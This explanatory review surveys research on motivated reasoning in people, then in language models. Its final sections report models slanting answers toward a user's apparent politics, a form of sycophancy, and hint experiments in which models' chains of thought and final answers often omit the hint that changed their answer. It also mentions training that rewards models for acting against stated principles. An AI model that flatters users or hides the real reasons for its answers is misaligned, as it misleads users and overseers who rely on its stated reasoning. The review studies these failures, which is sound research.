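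The studies are good evidence that careful thinkers combine a simple signal with their beliefs more sensibly than others do. But the word TRUE leaves nothing to calculate and no methods to criticise, and those are the tasks in which skill could help people reach the conclusion they want. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge this, and that none of their statements concerned an entrenched dispute such as gun control. Their calculation also takes each person's starting belief as given, so it would miss any bias that had shaped that belief.

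*Sorting fact from fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge news on politicized subjects, suggests that people show more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones. People with higher cognitive ability were better at judging items correctly, even when the right answer contradicted their own position. On some topics, though, higher ability amplified the slant toward their own position.

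### Separating what people want from what they expect

The simplest way to separate the effect of prior beliefs from the effect of wishes is to ask people what they already believe and adjust for their answers. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the slant they found fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. That favours wishes as the explanation, but survey questions measure beliefs only roughly, and any effect of prior beliefs they miss still looks like an effect of wishes.

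In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) had some participants judge the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its result. These judgments gave an impartial standard to compare with the judgments of people who knew the result. Across four experiments with 4,010 participants, people's preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased their judgments.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) designed an experiment that made prior beliefs irrelevant. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions on nine political topics, including crime, refugees and climate change. For each question, a participant gave a number that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then got a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than her number. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was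 always wrong, and she estimated the chance that it came from True News. Because she thought higher and lower were equally likely, neither message should have changed her view of which source had sent it.

In Thaler's model, a person judges the source like this:

logit P(true source | message) = logit p + log [P(message | true source) / P(message | fake source)] + φ(m₁ − m₂)

Here logit p is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance, before any message arrives, that the source is true. The middle term is the strength of the evidence, which is zero because both sources are equally likely to send either message. The terms m₁ and m₂ measure how attractive it would be for the source to be true or fake, given the message, and φ measures how much that attraction sways her answer. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, φ is zero and her answer stays at p.

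Participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The difference was significant on eight of the nine topics, and Thaler found the effect again in a new sample a year later. Participants' trust in messages on neutral questions fell in between. This is the clearest evidence here that people's wishes influenced their judgments. It could be misleading if people had misstated their midpoints, but Thaler checked for this and found it unlikely to explain the result.

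Arithmetic tasks also limit the influence of expectations, since few people have prior beliefs about a sum. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024) found, in experiments with thousands of people, that participants used the possibility of an honest mistake to justify their behaviour. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes the result as people making basic addition errors when these lead to more pleasant beliefs.

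Researchers can also pay people for accurate answers. Payment should shrink a slant that comes from wanting a particular conclusion, while people who already want the truth have no reason to abandon a prior belief for money. But payment may also make people check answers they would otherwise have left alone, so a smaller slant wouldn't prove that they had wanted a particular conclusion. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* reports that, in a survey experiment on an energy law, partisan reasoning depended on whether people had an explicit inducement to form an accurate opinion, which fits either explanation.

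In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that only an experiment that changes what people want to believe can show whether selective reasoning is a bias or a sensible use of prior beliefs. Little and Nunnari tried this by changing the order in which people received information. Someone who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same belief whatever the order. But when people learn first which side they are on, what they want to believe can affect how they interpret everything that follows.

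Their first study used six real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show any of the 1,500 participants either Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised her stated chance of voting for a proposition by about 12 points, more than twice the effect of reading an argument for it. But seeing the endorsement before the argument rather than after did not increase its effect. The estimated difference was slightly below zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than one point.

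In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write arguments for or against propositions, with a bonus for being persuasive. Participants who learned their side after reading the information became more favourable to it, with a gap of 7.1 points between those arguing for and against. Among those who knew their side before reading, the gap was 11.8 points. Prior beliefs can't explain the extra 4.7 points, because the sides were assigned at random.

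Thaler's participants favoured their party, but Little and Nunnari's first group did not, perhaps because the ballot propositions were unfamiliar and lacked the established link to a party that Kahan's theory requires. Together, the experiments suggest that wishes and prior beliefs both slant people's judgments, but they don't show that the effect of wishes grows with reasoning skill.

### Why the difference matters for a moral judgment

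Suppose the voter is 80% sure, from what she has read, that executions don't deter murder. Four sound studies then appear, each with a result that is twice as likely if executions deter murder as if they don't. If 80% was her honest estimate, the odds she gives her belief fall from four to one in favour to four to one against, leaving her only 20% sure. She may still oppose executions, but she now knows that abolishing them could lead to more murders.

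If she wants it to be true that executions don't deter, and knows enough statistics to find a reason to dismiss each study, she stays at 80%. If the four studies had split evenly, an honest reader who started at 80% would have stayed there, because the evidence would have favored neither side. She would have risen to 94% by accepting the two studies she liked and dismissing the other two.

Even a prior belief that began as a wish can be corrected if the person who holds it reads new evidence fairly. Little and Nunnari note that people whose motives affect only their starting beliefs will eventually converge as information accumulates. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* found in two large experiments that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party endorsements, while getting them to think harder did not. We would expect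 this result if people often follow their party because they know little else about the policy.

A voter who suspects herself of wishful thinking needs a different remedy, because she can explain away each new study. Like Celniker and Ditto's blinded participants, she could judge the quality of a study's methods before looking at its results.

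## Do skilled reasoners make better moral judgments?

The voter could interpret all the data on deterrence correctly and still have to decide whether the state may execute a murderer. Nobody can score that judgment as right or wrong, so psychologists study what influences it. If people reach a verdict first and find their reasons afterwards, a skilled reasoner will mostly find better reasons for the verdict she would have reached anyway. But skill might improve the verdict if reasons can change it.

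Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that a moral judgment usually begins as an intuition. A person feels at once that an act is good or bad, without being aware of any steps that led her there. She starts to reason when somebody asks her to justify herself, and she then behaves more like a lawyer defending a client than like a judge. Haidt illustrates this with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately say that it was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention the dangers of inbreeding, until they remember the contraception, or suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, although the story rules that out. Many end up saying they can't explain it but just know it is wrong.

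These people behave as Schwitzgebel and Ellis would expect of rationalizers, losing one reason after another but keeping their verdict. But they might also sensibly think the siblings took a risk and were lucky. Incest is also an unusually strong taboo, and people may reason more openly about questions that disgust them less. Haidt took much of his evidence from research on non-moral judgments and offered his theory as plausible, not established.

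The theory allows that reasoning can sometimes change a verdict. A person may argue herself out of a weak intuition, or imagine herself in someone else's position and feel a new one. Haidt thinks people rarely do this alone, except perhaps philosophers, and more often change their minds when someone else makes them see the matter differently. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine replies that private reasoning has more influence than this, partly because a quick reaction may come from earlier reasoning that has become automatic. Someone who argued herself out of eating meat years ago may now feel revolted by a steak without thinking about it.

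### Judging other people's arguments

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, accept that people reason in a biased way when alone, and argue that this is because reasoning evolved for persuading others and deciding whose arguments to believe. Someone trying to persuade has little use for objections to her own side. She can also save effort by starting with a weak argument and improving it only if her listeners object. When she is the listener, she has to be more careful, or others could easily mislead her. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be lazy about their own arguments but good at judging other people's.

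In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), participants solved logic problems and wrote down an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't recognize their own argument, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in another, and they rejected it more often when their answer had been wrong.

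If that is how people reason, they should do better in groups. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the player must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4, but the right choice is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 9% of students working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75% of groups.

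Someone who solves the card puzzle can prove the answer to the rest of the group, but nobody can prove a position on the death penalty that way. The benefit of group discussion also depends on disagreement. When everyone in a group already agrees, they give each other more arguments for the shared view and nobody objects, so Mercier and Sperber expect discussion to make them more extreme. If the voter's friends all oppose the death penalty, they could give her many good arguments against it without testing any of them.

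### Principles that change with the victim's name

If people pick their principles to suit a verdict, a detail they consider irrelevant should be able to change which principle they pick. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter in deciding whether to harm him for the greater good. Most (87%) said race should not matter, and the same share said this of nationality.

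In the experiment whose two versions differed least, 176 students and members of the public read about an overcrowded lifeboat that would sink unless someone threw a dying man overboard. Half read that the man was named Chip Ellsworth III, which most people took to be a white man's name, and half that he was named Tyrone Payton, which most took to be a Black man's. Participants judged the act and then rated two general principles, one allowing the deaths of innocent people for a greater good and one forbidding killing them whatever the result. Liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice, and the principle behind it, when the victim was Chip (P = 0.02). More conservative participants showed no reliable difference. When asked, 92% of the members of the public said they would not have answered differently about a man of another race.

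Conservatives showed their own slant when 144 students judged a military attack in Iraq that foreseeably killed civilians. The conservatives' approval was about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale when Americans attacked and Iraqi civilians died than when Iraqi insurgents attacked and American civilians died. This comparison is less exact than the lifeboat one because the attackers and their cause changed along with the victims.

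Another 38 students judged Chip's case and Tyrone's one after the other. All of them said that race should not matter, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.98. But liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing to accept the sacrifice of either man. Checking their answers for consistency would have revealed nothing wrong, because they applied the principle they had settled on for the first victim to the second. The sample was small, though, and Uhlmann and colleagues seem to have counted each student's two nearly identical answers as separate evidence, which would make the result (P = 0.03) look stronger than it is.

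Only one of the experiments tried to change what people wanted. Before judging the attack, students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag", or multicultural ones, such as "diversity". Those given the patriotic words approved more of the attack that killed Iraqis, by 4.17 to 3.59 on the seven-point scale. Other researchers have often failed to replicate this kind of priming experiment, so the lifeboat experiment is better evidence. The experiments suggest that people's stated principles can follow a verdict they prefer, but none measured reasoning skill, so they don't show whether good reasoners do this more or less than others.

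### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Professional philosophers practise applying principles to cases, so they ought to notice when a verdict doesn't fit a principle. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) gave philosophers and other people pairs of well-known dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path.

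When Switch comes first, most people accept it and then condemn Push. When Push comes first, they condemn it and then tend to condemn Switch too, because the two cases look so alike. The order doesn't change whether either act is right, but it affected the philosophers' judgments as much as everyone else's, even among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics.

Philosophers often explain the difference between the cases by the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether they agreed with it. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first (P = 0.02).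 The figure was 70% when two pairs of dilemmas had both encouraged people to treat similar cases differently, and 28% when both had encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Order did not affect other participants' answers about the doctrine, perhaps because few of them saw how it related to the dilemmas. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers use their skill less to apply stable principles than to choose principles that justify verdicts they reached for other reasons.

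One philosopher commented on the post that many people think ethics should work by adjusting principles to fit judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel answered that a rationalizer may well arrive at a true principle. But these philosophers' principles depended on something they would not accept as a reason.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the dilemmas, but the order of the dilemmas affected them as much as it affected the others. Across the whole sample, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally good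 or bad when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. The order had no less effect on philosophers who claimed expertise on these very dilemmas, or who said that their opinions had been stable beforehand.

Wording had a larger effect. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, and 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

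The effect on principles did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman couldn't say why, because too few philosophers had taken the test under the original conditions. Which dilemmas philosophers had read did affect their views on a different principle, whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming him at a distance (P = 0.02). So there is good evidence that training and reflection failed to protect philosophers from irrelevant influences, but only weak evidence that training made them better at inventing principles to match their verdicts. These philosophers may have rationalized a verdict, but they had no reason to want Switch to come out as permissible.

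Later results are slightly more favorable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes a study that tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five common biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases too, but they had a small advantage on some problems.

### How ethics professors live

If studying ethics improved people's moral judgment, it might also improve their behavior. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compares ethics professors with other professors, mostly other philosophers, on 18 measures of behavior, including voting, answering students' emails, paying conference fees and leaving rubbish behind in meeting rooms. Fifteen of the measures showed no significant difference. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries (8.5% against 5.7%),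 and two measures of charitable giving gave conflicting results. Ethicists did the worse thing 30.1% of the time, averaged over 17 of the measures, compared with 31.0% for other philosophers.

The measures are a mixed collection, as Schwitzgebel and Rust admit, and people can judge well but fail to act on their judgments. Ethicists' opinions did differ from other professors'. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) describes a survey in which 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other departments.

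The meat figures are some evidence against the view that skilled reasoners mainly defend what suits them, because people who judge their own meat-eating to be wrong aren't using their skill to excuse it. But people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists, and a strict opinion is easy to hold if you don't act on it. Rust and Schwitzgebel also suggest that reflection might improve conduct only on the specific topics an ethicist works on. Audiences at environmental ethics sessions left less rubbish than other audiences (3% against 12%), though the first figure comes from only 67 people.

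### When an argument changes a verdict

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) used the brother and sister case again to test whether an argument could change people's judgments, which Haidt had found they wouldn't change. Some participants read a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, roughly that making love adds to the love in the world. Others read a stronger argument that people evolved a disgust at incest because inbreeding harms children, so the disgust is no guide when the couple can't conceive. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one, but only if they had time to think about it. Haidt's critics would hope for this result, because people can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones by quick feelings alone.

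The result did not replicate in two larger studies of Czech students, both planned in advance and reported in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022). Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes of thinking time made any difference. Among 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, and it was no larger for those who had time to think.

Asking people to reflect doesn't reliably push them towards one kind of verdict either. In another of their experiments, Paxton and colleagues found that people who reflected more were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. But *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules but not to consequences. Even if one of these findings proved general, we couldn't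 call the change an improvement without already knowing whether rules or consequences should take priority.

University courses give people more time and more arguments than laboratory experiments do. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity, according to UC Riverside (2020).

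The researchers also had campus dining receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among the rest. Many of these students liked meat and did not want to hear that they should give it up, so this is better evidence than the incest experiments that moral teaching can lead people to an unwelcome conclusion.

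It doesn't show that the philosophical argument caused the change, because the students might have responded to the video or to what they thought their teachers and classmates expected. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a follow-up in which 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half of them also watched footage of factory farms. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage made no detectable difference. This suggests that the argument or the discussion changed students' views, although the study had no comparison group that hadn't been taught about meat. Teaching can also change what people eat without a moral argument. Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* describes a randomized trial in which a single lecture on the health and environmental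 harms of meat led students to buy modestly less of it.

A class could also lead students to the wrong conclusion. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. Someone who thinks those philosophers are wrong would see the same receipts as evidence that a skilled teacher can make students' judgment worse.

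### Judges on and off their own ground

Judges have to decide disputes that involve their politics, but they are trained to set their politics aside. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether they can do this in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), a study of 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Participants decided whether someone had broken a law, and the researchers varied politically charged details that should not have affected the answer.

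In one problem, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked whether a police officer had broken the law by passing information to a family-counselling centre. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of egalitarian individualists among the public, who favour equality and personal freedom, said the officer had broken the law, as did 53% of hierarchical communitarians, who favour traditional authority and shared values. When the centre opposed abortion, the two groups' answers diverged, and 60% of the egalitarian individualists said so.

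The answers of the judges and of 217 practising lawyers did not follow their outlooks in this way, but those of 284 law students were only modestly less slanted than the public's. Yet judges of different outlooks were as divided as the public over climate change and the legalization of marijuana. Their resistance to bias seems to come from something they learned about deciding legal cases, and it didn't carry over to other subjects. This fits the gun-control experiments, where general reasoning skill helped little and numerate people had no special training in setting aside their views on guns.

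The researchers could not assign people to become judges, so the result may arise because fair-minded law students are more likely to stay in the profession. The judges also answered invented problems with nothing at stake. Their agreement was about what the law said rather than whether it was just, and a judge can apply a cruel law impartially.

### Slavery

Educated people wrote both the defences of slavery and many of the arguments against it. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery as unjust in his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, where he also suggested that Black people were naturally inferior to white people. He owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. In 1832, after Virginia's legislature debated ending slavery, Thomas Roderick Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, published a long defence of slavery. He drew on history, scripture and economics, and argued that freeing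 and deporting enslaved people would ruin the state.

Thomas Clarkson's learning, by contrast, led him to oppose slavery. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He knew little about the subject and mainly wanted the prize. He won, and by his own account he then couldn't stop thinking that, if what he had written was true, somebody ought to put a stop to slavery. He gave up a career in the church, spent years collecting evidence from sailors, and helped to lead the campaign that persuaded Parliament to abolish the British slave trade in 1807. Unlike Dew, who wrote for readers whose wealth depended on his conclusion, Clarkson owned no slaves and had no earlier opinion to defend.

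People who had escaped from slavery made arguments that slaveholders had strong reasons not to look for. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass pointed out that southern states punished enslaved people for crimes and made it illegal to teach them to read. Nobody passes such laws about cattle, so the slaveholders' own laws treated enslaved people as responsible human beings, and slaveholders could not consistently deny this when someone claimed rights for enslaved people.

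Few slaveholders had to answer him in front of their neighbours. Southern states suppressed antislavery writing, and from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions without debating them. Defenders of slavery could therefore improve their arguments for readers who already agreed, much as Mercier and Sperber would predict of any group without dissenters.

Argument alone did not end slavery. Parliament voted to end it in most British colonies in 1833, soon after a large revolt in Jamaica, and paid the owners £20 million. Ending it in the United States took a civil war. Many slaveholders heard the case against slavery and never accepted it. Calling abolition an improvement also relies on a moral standard that doesn't come from the history itself, though few people now would dispute it.

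### What tips reasoning towards correction

Haidt says people might reason objectively about a moral question when they have enough time, they want to be accurate, they have no earlier judgment to justify, and the answer threatens neither their relationships nor their deepest commitments. Clarkson met most of these conditions when he wrote his essay. The philosophers in the reflection experiment did too, and they still went wrong, so the conditions don't guarantee a sound judgment and may only remove the incentive to defend a bad one.

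A personal stake matters because it gives people a reason to stop looking once they have found an excuse. Paharia, Vohs and Deshpandé (2013) found that people accepted economic justifications for sweatshop labour more readily when they wanted the product, and concluded that thinking can either support such excuses or help people resist them. The students who bought less meat also had a stake, but it was small compared with a plantation owner's.

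Opponents can raise objections that a person with a stake won't look for herself. The evidence for this is strong on logic puzzles, where someone can demonstrate the answer, and weaker on moral questions. Haidt expects two people with strong opposing intuitions to argue without persuading each other, and perhaps to end up further apart. An opponent is more likely to help when both sides already accept something she can appeal to, as Douglass did with the slaveholders' laws. Professional norms can partly replace an opponent, because a judge knows which considerations her colleagues would reject. But norms also protect whatever the profession takes for granted, and many American judges in Douglass's time enforced the laws he was attacking.

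The voter has a stake in her friends' approval, follows no professional rule about which reasons count, and spends her time with people who agree with her. The last of these is the easiest to change. She could show her case against executions to a well-informed person who supports them and ask where it fails.

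## Do language models reason toward favoured conclusions?

A voter who doesn't know anyone who supports the death penalty could show her case to a language model instead. A model has no friends to offend and no livelihood to lose, so the incentives behind identity-protective cognition don't apply to it. Other things could still pull its answers toward one side. The prompt might assign it a persona, such as a supporter of a party, or include a cue that favours one answer, such as a remark that an expert chose it. The user might make it obvious what she hopes to hear. Training might have rewarded one kind of answer more than another. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that when training rewards a model for acting against its stated principles, the model produces more reasoning that justifies such conduct.

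Here, "motivated" describes only behaviour. A model's reasoning is motivated if its answers shift toward the conclusion that one of these influences favours and its written reasons support the shifted answer. A person may misread a table about handgun bans to protect a friendship. A model could show the same measured slant by imitating such people, since its training text probably describes many of them.

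### Models told to take a side

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas based on four political and social attributes. The models then had to do two tasks from experiments on people, telling true headlines from false ones and interpreting numerical evidence like that in Kahan's gun-control tables. Models with personas were up to 9% worse at judging headlines than models without them. On gun control, models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret the evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics.

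The 90% is a relative increase, so the slant in percentage points depends on how often the persona was right about uncongenial evidence. Rises from 40% to 76% and from 10% to 19% are both increases of 90%, but the first is a slant of 36 points and the second a slant of 9. The 90% figure is also a maximum, so it describes the most slanted result, not a typical model. By the same measure, the less numerate people in Kahan's experiment were 93% more likely to read a congenial table correctly (52% against 27%). In relative terms, the largest slant among the models was about as large as the average slant among those people.

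Dash and colleagues also tried prompts meant to reduce the bias, but these mostly failed, possibly because they conflicted with the instruction to answer as a partisan. If a model answers as it predicts a partisan would, telling it to be objective may only make it imitate a partisan who claims to be objective. A model could also have learned how each side tends to misread the table from descriptions of Kahan's well-known experiment.

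Political personas can affect how models handle tasks that have nothing to do with politics. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) gave three older models political preferences and asked them to spot a "Merlin" pattern in sentences that had been labelled at random. Each model saw several advisers' political opinions and results on the task, and could then consult one of two advisers. When one adviser shared the model's politics but did no better than guessing, and the other usually disagreed with its politics but was right 80% of the time, the models chose the like-minded adviser at least 70% of the time. People had behaved similarly in the 2019 experiment that the study copied.

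If the persona produces the slant, removing the persona should reduce it. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told models to respond to messages as a neutral, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The models generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques when responding as neutral users, though some models differed. Their endorsements became more polarized when they responded as partisans, especially when the messages used those techniques.

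### Models without a persona

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether models show the human pattern without being assigned a persona. They repeated four experiments that political scientists had run on 8,558 people in total. In one, the energy-law experiment, the researchers had tried to make some participants follow their party by telling them they would have to justify their party affiliation. They had tried to make others aim for accuracy by telling them they would have to justify their opinion of the law. The other three experiments covered fracking and carbon nanotubes, oil drilling and immigration, and tax cuts and education.

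Pate and colleagues gave ten models the same information and questions, and collected at least 44 responses for each version of each experiment, though sometimes fewer than 44 were usable. If the models reasoned as people had, the versions that raised support among people should have raised it among models too. The researchers tested this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two groups rank the same items. No model showed a strong positive correlation in any experiment. The two highest statistically significant correlations were moderate, at 0.53 for GPT-4o mini and 0.42 for a Mistral model, both on the energy law. On oil drilling and immigration, GPT-4o mini's correlation was −0.26.

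The result held when the researchers asked some of the models to give reasons before answering. It also held in the fracking and nanotube experiment when they gave models detailed profiles, including age, income, party and ideology. So giving a model a persona doesn't always make it reproduce the human pattern. Perhaps models imitate partisans well only when the partisan answer is obvious, as it is with guns but not with carbon nanotubes.

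Refusals weaken the evidence. Only three of the ten models answered often enough for the researchers to include them in all four experiments, and the researchers excluded four of the five reasoning models from at least two. The excluded models might have behaved differently.

A more basic limit is that Pate and colleagues measured resemblance to people, and a model can be slanted without resembling them. A model that favoured the same side in every version of an experiment could still have a correlation near zero, because the correlation depends on how its answers change between versions. The models did something like this on fracking and nanotubes, expressing support in almost every version. A model with no party also has no party position of its own to follow when the prompt mentions one. The researchers compared the models with Democrats where they could, because many models lean left,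 but leaning left isn't the same as wanting to stay in good standing with Democrats.

Taken with Dash's experiment, this suggests that models can adopt a partisan slant on request but don't necessarily have one by default. It doesn't show that they have none, because Pate and colleagues asked for opinions, which have no correct answers to check against, and didn't use the gun-control table. A cleaner test would give a model both versions of that table with no persona. If the model read one version correctly more often than the other, it would have a slant of its own. Neither study tests whether a model's slant grows with its capability.

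### What the user seems to want

Few people assign a model a political identity before asking it about politics, but many reveal their own. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separately tested two ways of doing this across 13 models and 450 political dilemmas. The user either stated an opinion or mentioned an identity that people associate with certain opinions. Models that moved further toward stated opinions didn't necessarily move further in response to identities. Giving the model a persona mostly changed its starting position and had a limited effect on how far the user could then move it.

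These results suggest that a persona and a user's politics are separate sources of slant. A company that removed partisan personas would still have to check whether its model agreed with whoever was asking. Even a model that ignored users' stated opinions might adjust its answer for a user who mentioned her church or union.

People can reveal their views through their choice of words alone, as when someone calls an estate tax a "death tax". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, changing the contested terms in a question while keeping its substance the same. The change in wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Answers also moved toward the user's position when the user stated a political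 ideology.

A reversal like this is a failed swap test. If the two questions are the same in substance, at least one of the verdicts depended on something irrelevant, though the test can't show which.

Sometimes the cue concerns a different subject from the question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes conversations about abortion in which the user also asked about gun control. The researchers rated each gun answer from 0, for free access to guns, to 10, for strict control. Grok's answers to users who presented themselves as strongly pro-life averaged 3.08, which leans toward gun rights. Its averages for every other group of users, including strongly pro-choice ones, fell between 4.5 and 5.3. A user's view of abortion is no evidence about what gun laws do, so Grok's answers most likely reflected a guess about the user's politics.

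Only Grok slanted its answers toward the user's politics, so not all language models do this, at least when the cue is this indirect. GPT's answers moved less than two-tenths of a point in the opposite direction, Gemma refused every gun question, and the rest showed no relationship. Even Grok slanted its answers in only one direction, since strongly pro-choice users didn't get stricter answers than everyone else.

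### A hint the reasons leave out

None of this shows whether a model's written reasons produce its verdict. In two of the experiments that Pate and colleagues repeated, participants also rated the arguments on each side. People's opinions matched their ratings more closely than the models' did, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 across the versions, compared with 0.19 to 0.77 for the models. When the researchers asked the models for reasons first, the match improved in six of the seven comparisons they could make. The reasons might have shaped the opinions, or the model might have produced ratings and reasons to fit an opinion it would have given anyway.

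Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by adding hints to questions. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. Then they ask again with a hint that favours B, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If it contains only subject-matter reasons for B, it has left out what probably changed the answer. The lifeboat experiment worked similarly, with the victim's name in place of the hint.

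In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) sort the results into three main groups. An answer is "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "resistant" if it keeps its original choice of a different option, and "aligned" if it would have chosen the hinted option without the hint. Someone who sees only the response to the hinted question can't easily tell a motivated answer from an aligned one, because both arrive at the hinted option and may include good arguments for it.

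Hint experiments from 2023 onwards found that models often failed to mention what had moved them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much broader test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions on academic subjects. Hints moved 10,276 answers, and in 69.7% of these cases the chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with little relation to their size, and it also depended on the kind of hint:

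| What the hint said | Answers it moved | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading system expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least are the most like ordinary social pressure and the closest to what the voter would bring to a conversation, such as the opinion of an authority she trusts or a reminder of the model's answer to her last week.

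These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main method used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for telltale words, gave rates of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for expert opinions. So when the hint was an expert's opinion, most chains of thought that failed the stricter main test probably mentioned the expert but argued for the answer on other grounds. The rates also depend on the hints. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, but used more explicit hints, so the difference doesn't show that the model had improved.

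Some of the answers would also have switched without any hint. When Young only moved the target answer to the top of the list, 186 answers changed to it. Chance could therefore explain some of the 650 changes in the first row of the table, but few of the thousands in the other rows. When a change was due to chance, the hint had no effect for the chain of thought to acknowledge.

Users often see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

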